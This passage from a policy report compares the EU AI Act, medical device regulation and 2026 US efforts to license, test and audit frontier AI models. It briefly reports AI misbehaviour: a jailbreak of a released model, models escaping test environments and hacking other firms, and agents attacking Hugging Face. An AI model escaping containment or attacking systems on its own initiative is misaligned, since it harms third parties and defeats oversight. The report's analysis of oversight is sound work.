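The official cost estimates date from 2021. The Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A supporting study for the Commission by Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated that creating a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year for upkeep.

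The figures differ so much because the first is for one system and the second is for a whole company. A large manufacturer that already has a quality system can spread the expense over many products. A start-up with a single hiring tool could spend more on the quality system than the Commission assumed an average AI system was worth. The amendments let small and medium-sized companies meet some of these obligations in simpler ways.

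Outside assessment is probably the smaller part of an AI provider's compliance costs, as it is for device makers under the MDR. If so, letting providers assess themselves will save them less than it seems, because they must still do the testing and write the documents.

### Arguments over the delay

The case for delay is that companies could not reasonably comply with requirements that were not yet specific. The European Commission argued in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) that missing standards and late designation of authorities and assessors were raising the cost of compliance. Germany illustrates the late designation. Its law implementing the Act cleared the upper house of parliament only in July 2026, according to TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*, almost two years after the Act entered into force.

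The shortage of assessors is a good reason to delay the rules for AI medical devices but a poor one to delay those for hiring systems, which do not need assessment by a notified body. For hiring systems, the argument for delay depends on the missing standards and authorities. Companies could have followed the general requirements in the meantime, though they risked having to redo the work.

Delay also has a lasting downside, because the rules mostly don't apply to systems that are already on sale. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. This gives companies a reason to launch early and put off major improvements, possibly including ones that would make a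 system fairer. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay merely bought the EU time. Team-NB objects that one extra year is too little for AI devices, because legislators had already let almost two years pass without enabling designations. Its members would earn fees from the assessments, but their experience with the MDR makes the warning credible.

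The European Parliament approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* (2026) announcement. How the Act should treat medical devices is still in dispute. In December 2026 the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned that the Parliament health committee's position on device reform would create exemptions from the AI Act and reduce independent checks. Testing companies stand to lose business from both changes.

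### What the record of AI medical devices shows

Medical devices are the main category of high-risk AI that both Europe and the United States already assess. The FDA reviews AI devices through its ordinary routes, mostly 510(k) clearance. *Approval of artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices in the USA and Europe (2015–20)* (Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger, 2021), the first large comparison, found 222 AI devices approved in the US and 240 with a CE mark in Europe. Of the 124 approved in both places, 80 (65%) were approved in Europe first.

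The paper suggested that possibly less rigorous evaluation in Europe might explain the order in which devices reached the two markets. The count cannot test this, since companies may also have filed first in their home market. The count is also out of date, because it covers a period when the old directives governed devices in Europe and let makers certify much more software themselves. The MDR has since moved most diagnostic software into classes that need a notified body.

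Later research has mostly examined one regulatory system at a time. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen et al., 2025) found peer-reviewed evidence for 66% of 173 CE-marked radiology products, up from 36% of 100 products in 2020. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) found that the FDA's public summaries reported a clinical performance study for about 56% of 903 devices.

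These percentages do not show that Europe demands more evidence. The European figure includes papers published after approval, while the American figure covers only what the FDA disclosed at the time of its decision. A notified body may also have seen unpublished studies. The rise from 36% to 66% is encouraging, but many of the papers measured only how accurately the software read images, not whether patients did better.

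The best evidence on failures comes from the United States. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) followed 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty (6.3%) were recalled, in 182 events, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

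The 6.3% recall rate for AI devices is not directly comparable with the 12.6% of all 510(k) devices recalled within nine years, because many of the AI devices had been on sale for only a short time. Early recalls are more informative, since they suggest that tests before sale could have caught some of the faults. The link between recalls and missing validation also suggests this, although it does not prove that validation would have prevented the recalls. Large listed companies accounted for most of the recalls, perhaps because their devices have more users who can notice a fault.

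The FDA, a public agency, authorised all these devices, often without requiring a clinical study. As with metal-on-metal hips, the problem seems to have been the low standard of evidence the 510(k) route required. No equivalent study exists for Europe, so nobody knows whether notified bodies would have caught more of the faults.

### Approving software updates in advance

Makers of AI devices also often want to retrain the software after approval, a problem that does not arise with hip implants. If every change needed a new review, makers might leave known errors in place, but without any new reviews, the product in use could soon differ from the one the assessor examined.

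In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to authorise planned changes to a device in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, describing the intended changes, how it will test each one, and its assessment of the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

The maker of the X-ray software might, for example, plan to retrain it every year on images from new hospitals. The plan could require each version, before release, to find at least 92% of cancers in a fixed set of test images, raise no more false alarms than the previous version, and perform equally well on each brand of scanner. A new function, such as detecting pneumonia, would fall outside the plan and need its own review.

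The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn after sale. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, but a change that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment does not count as one. For medical devices, the MDR separately requires the notified body to approve changes that could affect safety or performance, even if they were planned. The revision proposed in December 2025 would ease this requirement by letting manufacturers and notified bodies agree on some changes in advance.

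The same rule gives the provider of the hiring system much more freedom. The provider writes the plan for future changes, assesses the plan itself and then decides whether each update stays within it. An authority might examine those decisions later, but no outsider has to approve them before the updated software starts ranking applicants.

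## Government approval of frontier AI models

In 2026 the US government took far more control over frontier models than Europe takes over hiring tools, whose providers can approve their own updates. It made Anthropic withdraw two models and decided when OpenAI could offer one of its models to the public. No American law requires a licence for such models, so officials acted through export controls and informal requests.

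### What a licence could cover

A government could license the training of a model, its release, or the company that develops it. The choice determines what evidence the agency can review.

An agency would decide whether to grant a licence to train before the model exists. It could examine the planned computing power, the results of smaller models and the developer's security. A refusal would prevent the developer from building the model, but the agency would be basing its decision on a forecast of what the model could do.

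A licence to release a model is the closest equivalent to the FDA's premarket approval (PMA). The agency could test the finished model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make biological weapons, and check whether users can get round its safeguards. However, a company may use a powerful model internally long before releasing it. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* criticises a 2025 Senate bill for not requiring companies to disclose models before training or internal use.

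A licence for the developer would work more like a banking licence. The agency would check the company's security, staff and testing procedures, then let it release models without seeking approval for each one. Officials would have fewer decisions to make, but a well-run company could still produce a dangerous model.

Instead of banning a model outright, the agency could restrict it to vetted users or require better safeguards before release. If the company runs the model on its own servers, officials can also order it withdrawn after release. That does not work for an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and keep a copy. Approval before release therefore matters most for open-weight models, yet Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them.

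### From the 2023 proposals to the 2026 order

OpenAI advocated government licensing of powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. President Biden's executive order that October required developers of the largest models to report safety-test results to the government, but did not require them to wait for approval. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

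Members of Congress also proposed two bills, neither of which passed. The U.S. Senate's 2024 bill *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* would have created the office within the Commerce Department. In 2025, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing by the Department of Energy before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that their bill would have covered any developer whose systems crossed a set level of computing power.

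Early in 2026 the White House still opposed a new regulator. It wrote in its policy framework that Congress must "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Then in April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and the administration changed its position.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It instructs agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before release.

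The order counts the 30 days back from the date when the developer plans to share the model with "other trusted partners", a selected group that receives it early. PPC Land, a trade news site, describes the period as 30 days before public release, but public release could come later. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model would not be covered just because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

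Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, interprets this as a rejection of "an FDA for AI", but points out that the same section creates the benchmark a mandatory system would need.

### The release controls of June and July 2026

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the version open to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but in practice the American public lost access too. Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, apparently prompted the action, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The government had run no formal test and had no agreed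 threshold for danger. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

The legal basis was weak. Under American export rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the country. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that this theory fits AI badly, because a model's future answers do not exist yet and the Commerce Department has said that potential access is not a release. The department also could not easily have put the models on its list of controlled items, because in May 2025 it had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights.

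The next case was OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it launched the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

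The White House says it finalised the voluntary framework on 1 August, but it did not publish the text. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, reports that the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies on 1 September to obtain the framework, its legal basis and the names of the companies taking part. Allen describes the framework as covering certain models whose code is not public, which would exclude open-weight models.

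### Judging the practice

The decisions were much quicker than the FDA's PMA reviews, which averaged about 20 months in the 2000s. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 was cleared 12 days after its limited launch. This comparison makes the AI controls look better than they were, though, because outsiders do not know what officials examined in those days, and Anthropic's customers lost a product they were already using. The order's 30-day limit also applies only to how early the government gets access, so officials may ask a company to wait indefinitely for a decision.

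The practice does badly on publishing its criteria. Keeping the cyber tests secret makes sense, because attackers could learn from them and developers could train models to pass them. But the government could publish the rest of the framework, including which risks count, who decides and what happens to a model above the threshold, without revealing the tests. Developers could benefit too, as firms do in Henry and Ottaviani's model when the reviewer commits to a standard early.

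A company that disagrees has little chance of an appeal. Under Section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, the order creates no right enforceable in court. Export-control law also exempts most such decisions from the usual court review of agency action. A company that agrees to a request, as OpenAI did, has no formal decision to challenge. A device maker, by contrast, can challenge an FDA refusal in court.

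Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that courts would immediately block a compulsory permit with no plausible basis in statute. The administration obtained much the same result without a formal permit that a court could strike down. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls the result an involuntary approval system, so the description does not come only from the administration's left-leaning critics.

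Political discretion is the most serious problem. The Center for American Progress points out that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and raises the hypothetical that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a new model and refuse it to the other. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The known facts therefore show that officials could have punished a company they disliked, but not that they did. Because the officials' reasons are secret, an accusation of abuse is as hard to establish as a defence under Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for capture.

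*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. An intelligence chief may bring better knowledge of foreign threats but is unlikely to bring more openness.

### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Two bills would create a legal basis for government control of frontier models. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, have produced a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the two bills with the FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards.

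| | US practice in 2026 | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government agencies, with access that developers volunteer | Independent verification organisations (IVOs) | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who decides | The executive branch, with no licensing law | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The Commerce Secretary |
| What the decision does | Officials ask for limits or use export controls | No release without approval | The Secretary can block a release |
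| Stage | Before release, and once after it | Before release | Before internal use as well as release |

The MONITOR Act is a true licensing system because a model stays off the market until the regulator approves it. Accredited private auditors, called IVOs, would test the models. This resembles the FDA's private review programme for 510(k) submissions, where the agency refused a few devices that the private reviewers had recommended. The new regulator could check the IVOs in a similar way if it had staff able to question their results. Much would also depend, as in Gujarat, on whether the developer chose and paid its IVO.

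Under the SAFE AI Act, models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This power is closer to a veto than a licence. If the agency is slow or short of staff, a model that needs a licence must wait for approval, but one subject only to a veto may go ahead.

The draft also covers development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, could require a developer to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the computing power and other inputs it uses. It could also require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. These powers would fill the gap MIRI found in the 2025 bill.

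The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Jacobs has complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". A company hacked this way could seek compensation from the developer even if nobody had told the model to attack. By contrast, PMA approval has protected device makers from many lawsuits under state law since the Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). The Act would also allow civil penalties and leave states free to pass stronger laws, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

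The MONITOR Act's main weakness is its timetable. The Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If the president signed the bill in June 2027, those measures would start in December 2028. Schiff will also have to reintroduce the bill, because it was introduced in December 2026 and lapses when the new Congress meets in January.

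Neither bill overrides stronger state laws. A draft that Senate negotiators had worked on in September would have done so, and would also have let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### What government testing bodies can do now

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It evaluates the capabilities and risks of American and foreign models. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers have since agreed to, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. But CAISI cannot compel access to a model or block its release. A draft bill described by the American Action Forum, another think tank, would establish CAISI in statute and give it its own funding. The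 June order provides no new money, and agencies must carry it out with whatever Congress has appropriated.

The James Madison Institute favours keeping pre-deployment testing voluntary. Developers would share models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release, which would need no new law. That might work well with cooperative companies, but a company with something to hide could decline.

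The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body also founded in 2023, tests frontier models through agreements with developers. It has no legal power to compel access or block a release.

The European Union has stronger powers on paper. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission when its general-purpose model meets the law's criteria for systemic risk, which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The company must test for and reduce these risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

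None of this amounts to a release licence, because a company that has met its duties can put a model on sale without waiting for the Commission's approval. Most companies are expected to show compliance through a voluntary code of practice, and the Commission has indicated that it will focus on whether signatories follow it, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

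Access can still be slow. The Commission did not confirm an agreement with Anthropic to examine Mythos until 1 June 2026, about two months after the model's launch. It had to negotiate because its power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began only in August. The next such case will test whether the new powers bring access sooner.

### The case for licensing

An agency that can refuse a licence can act on what it finds. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal that would make CAISI evaluations compulsory but would not let CAISI block a model. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Gujarat results suggest that evaluation without the power to act would achieve less. Emergency authority to halt a model could provide some of that power without requiring a licence for every release, but officials would have to use it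 before release to stop an open-weight model.

Governments also know things that private assessors do not. The NSA can compare a model's hacking abilities with secret vulnerabilities and with what it knows about foreign attackers. This is a strong argument for having the government run some of the tests, but a weaker one for leaving every decision to officials, because a private assessor's staff could obtain security clearances, as defence contractors' employees do.

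A public agency also doesn't lose a client when it refuses to approve a company's model. But the government has a conflict of interest because it buys AI. OpenAI signed a contract to supply models for the Defense Department's classified systems while Anthropic was in a dispute with the same department. Separating the licensing agency from the departments that buy models would reduce this conflict.

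### Objections and replies

An agency may lack the staff to test every model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers submit 20 models a year and the agency can finish 12 evaluations. Each year, eight models would be released without a finished evaluation if a missed deadline means approval, or added to a growing queue if it means refusal. A licensing law therefore needs to fund staff as well as set a deadline. Providing enough staff is easier for frontier AI than it was for medical devices because there are few developers. The Center for American Progress counts three American companies with a clear lead and names three others that are developing frontier models.

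Delay could also help competitors abroad. Stratfor warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the June controls could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. That summer's waits of under three weeks were probably too short to change which country leads, but a backlog could make them much longer. Some delay is useful, because under the June order selected partners can use a model early to find and repair weaknesses in hospitals, banks and utilities before attackers have it.

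Licensing can protect established companies, as Stigler feared. OpenAI's support for it in 2023 is consistent with that concern, though the company may also have been sincerely worried about safety. A high threshold for requiring a license would exempt small developers, which cannot afford to train frontier models anyway. It would not help a challenger that had just caught up, which would need the same deadlines and criteria as its larger rivals.

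Established companies may also seek weak rules. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. It would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. The draft's thresholds were at least specific enough for critics to dispute, unlike the unpublished federal framework.

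The James Madison Institute mainly objects that any control point will "inevitably" become a political tool for later administrations. "Inevitably" is too strong, because Congress has pressured the FDA for decades without turning device approval into a routine reward for political allies. But the FDA works under a statute and publishes its reasons, and the 2026 controls have neither safeguard. The Center for American Progress proposes mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override whenever an administration restricts a model.

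Constitutional law may require some of this in any case. Whether model weights count as speech is unsettled, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing law include free-speech protections. Courts have required American governments that license films or other speech in advance to apply clear standards, decide promptly, allow quick judicial review and bear the burden of justifying a refusal. An AI agency that followed those rules would have to explain each refusal to a judge, who could examine classified evidence in private.

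## Accredited private auditors of frontier AI developers

A government could license private auditors to assess the companies that build frontier models instead of judging every model itself. Illinois and California passed laws on such audits in 2026, and a bill in Congress would license auditors nationally. The state laws mainly concern how a company manages its risks, and none of them requires a developer to get outside approval before releasing a model.

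### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets," in which the government would set safety outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to pay one of these regulators for oversight, and the government would hold the regulators accountable for the results, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

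For example, the government might require that no model give meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon. One private regulator might rely on tests by biologists, while another might insist that developers remove certain material from the training data. Each developer would choose between them, and a developer that no licensed regulator would accept could not meet its legal duty.

The EU's system for medical devices is similar to regulatory markets, but its notified bodies apply requirements that legislators and standards organisations have written. In a regulatory market, the private regulator would write most of the detailed rules as well as check compliance, so a lenient one could do more damage. The government would also need to measure the outcomes, which is hard when the harm it wants to prevent has never happened.

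### Certification in exchange for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. The government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, each with its own technical standards and methods. A developer could apply to one of them for a certificate that it meets a heightened standard of care. Certification would protect the developer from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) when users misuse its models.

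If a criminal used a certified company's model to commit fraud, the certificate would protect the company when the victims sued. The company would still have to answer claims under civil rights or consumer protection law. As Ball words the proposal, it would also remain liable for harm that a model caused without any misuse, such as an agent hacking another company on its own initiative.

A developer that failed an audit would lose its legal protection but could go on selling its models. The certificate is therefore valuable to developers only to the extent that it prevents lawsuits. Few developers will apply if courts seldom hold them responsible for what users do. If courts often do, many will apply, but victims will give up a valuable right to compensation.

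Ball would certify companies instead of individual models, because developers already update their models almost weekly and any legal definition of a frontier model soon goes out of date. A company-wide certificate could also cover models that a developer uses only internally. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law. OpenAI could benefit from this kind of protection, although Ball proposed it before joining the company.

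### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for the audits themselves. Auditors would check a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, the theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

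Because audits differ in how much they can establish, the proposal grades them by AI Assurance Level (AAL):

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more confidential information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company.
- AAL-3 takes still less on trust and examines more of the company's systems and procedures.
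- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels, so even an honest auditor could miss a deliberate fraud like the one at the breast implant maker PIP.

An accreditation programme would certify the auditors, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" would supervise the programme. The non-profit would be modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American listed companies. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The proposal does not settle who should pay for audits, but it calls for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay. It also calls for standard contract terms, so that companies cannot seek out an auditor who will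 favour them.

A bad report would carry no automatic legal penalty. Pressure would come from insurers, investors and government buyers, who could demand an audit before doing business with a developer. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models or insure AI risks and might gain from a larger market, but they are frank about how little current audits can prove.

### The state laws of 2026

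| Law | Duty on developers | Who approves auditors | Who chooses and pays | Effect of an audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit for large frontier developers, from 2028 | No state approval needed | The developer | The company publishes the findings; the state can seek fines for violations |
| California SB 813 | None | A state agency, under criteria due by January 2028 | The assessed company may pay | Relevant evidence in court, but not conclusive |
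| California AB 1405 | None | Auditors must register with the state from 2029 | The audited company may pay | The company receives a report |
| Connecticut pilot | None | The state may approve up to five IVOs | Typically the developer | Some help in court, but not full protection |
| Virginia HB 797 | None | A state commission is studying a licensing system | Undecided | Undecided |

Only Illinois requires an audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An outside auditor checks every year whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on the framework and public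 reporting.

The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may forbid copying or note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials are also entitled only to a redacted copy, so when they decide whether to act, they may lack some of the evidence that the auditor saw.

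Illinois does not accredit the auditors, so its scheme lacks one of the main features of the EU's notified bodies. Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), expects a shortage of suitable firms, because financial auditors know little about AI safety and safety researchers often lack audit experience or sufficient independence. The law firm puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so publicity may worry developers more than the fine.

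*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large developers but had not required audits. California's two new laws set up a supply of auditors but do not require anyone to use them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*).

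Under AB 1405, anyone selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws must join a public register from 2029. Applicants must describe their methods and qualifications, but the state does not test their competence before registering them. It can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to correct the violation. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also bars people from auditing work they helped to design, or a subject they were responsible for at the audited company within the past year.

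Legislators weakened one protection before passing the bill. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit.

Supervision may be expensive for such a small industry. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the state agency's estimate that the 2025 version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 20 auditors registered and their fees covered the whole cost, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year. The agency can charge less, but taxpayers would then make up the difference.

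### How California's liability shield disappeared

SB 813 became law, although the Institute for Law and AI wrote that it had failed. It passed without the shield from tort claims for certified developers that the institute's essay describes. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that a company has been audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from its AI. A jury could treat the audit as a sign of care and still find the company liable.

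A summary by the California State Assembly describes an earlier version with a new state commission and optional assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The final law drops both. An existing agency runs the scheme, and the audits defined in the law concern the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

The law sets a deadline of January 2028 for the application rules and criteria, so the first approvals could come later. The agency is also to consider whether applicants can assess a system "in operation", but the law does not mention testing before release. Press reports made the law sound stronger than it is. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, writes that the state must certify organisations by January 2028 and that these organisations can test models before release.

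Developers have little legal reason to hire a Californian independent verification organization (IVO), because the state doesn't require them to and gives them no legal protection if they do. Demand could still come from customers, insurers or the Illinois audit rule. Connecticut's pilot gives developers slightly more reason, since certification there is meant to help companies in court. Virginia may follow with a licensing bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

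### The FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two kinds of private review.

The first resembles the Illinois audit. Every large frontier developer would have to hire an outsider each year to check that it followed its own published framework. A developer would count as large if, over three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

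The second applies to very large developers, which have revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. A licensed IVO would judge whether the company's framework and practices were good enough, as well as whether the company followed them. Judging whether they are good enough sets a much more demanding test than checking compliance, because a company can fully comply with a weak framework.

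A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the IVOs. Each applicant would have to submit its tests and methods and show that it was independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored.

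That exception rewards auditors for reporting faults, which is useful when the client would prefer silence. It could also encourage them to protect themselves by making so many recommendations that the important ones might get lost.

The standard leaves a lot of room for judgement. Protection is adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer expects $100 billion of benefits from a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes easily, even though many people would find that risk unacceptable. An IVO could approve almost any model if it accepted generous forecasts of the benefits.

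The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the transparency and reporting rules. A 30-day violation could therefore cost $30 million, ten times the highest fine in Illinois.

These provisions come from the July text. Trahan had revised the bill by December, so the licensing of IVOs may have changed. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the Democratic sponsors, wanted in August to add rules on containing models. Like the other bills of 2026, the FRONTIER Act will lapse in January unless Congress acts first.

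### Company audits and checks before release

A yearly audit can uncover weak security, missing records or managers who overrule their safety staff. These problems affect every model the company builds, including those it never releases. But a yearly audit is poorly timed to catch a dangerous model before its release. If a developer releases a model every two months, six will come out between audits, and on average each will have been available for about six months before the next audit.

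In Illinois, developers must publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release. Large developers must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part, though they may report that none did. The yearly auditor can check that the company published the report, but by then people may already have downloaded the model if its weights are open.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act also defines an IVO's assessment as a review of the developer's framework, governance and protections, which is closer to a company audit than to a test of one model. The MONITOR Act would instead make IVO tests part of each release decision.

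*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors examine slow-changing matters such as governance at intervals, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Automated checks would track changes between reviews. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding remained valid, and the finding would lapse when those conditions no longer held. The design is sensible, but a review after release comes too late to prevent that release. A legislature that wanted pre-deployment assurance would have to require the review before release.

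### What existing outside assessments show

Outside assessors already evaluate frontier models, but Brundage and colleagues write that most of these assessments rely on public information and on products anyone can use. When a developer opens its records, it usually does so under a private contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can strongly influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes. This makes it hard to compare how long assessments lasted, and readers may never learn that an assessor had only a few days.

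METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated the Hugging Face incident in 2026 using about $400,000 of API credits. According to Stan, OpenAI provided the credits for free, and METR used them to run a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

The gift shows how an assessor can depend on a developer without receiving a fee, though it does not show that METR was lenient. The computing alone was worth nearly two-thirds of what the FDA charges to review a PMA application, and without the donation a small non-profit might have had to run a narrower inquiry. METR also had to trust OpenAI's model to analyse evidence about a related model accurately. METR could reduce the risk of error by repeating part of the work with another company's model, at further expense.

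The rules in Illinois might not prevent a similar arrangement. They forbid financial interests between auditor and developer and fees that depend on the audit's result, but free credits need not involve either. Requiring disclosure of free computing would at least let readers judge its influence.

Access and money would not solve every problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains very difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want them to. An audit can also cover too little. The same organisation's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

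### Whether competition raises or lowers standards

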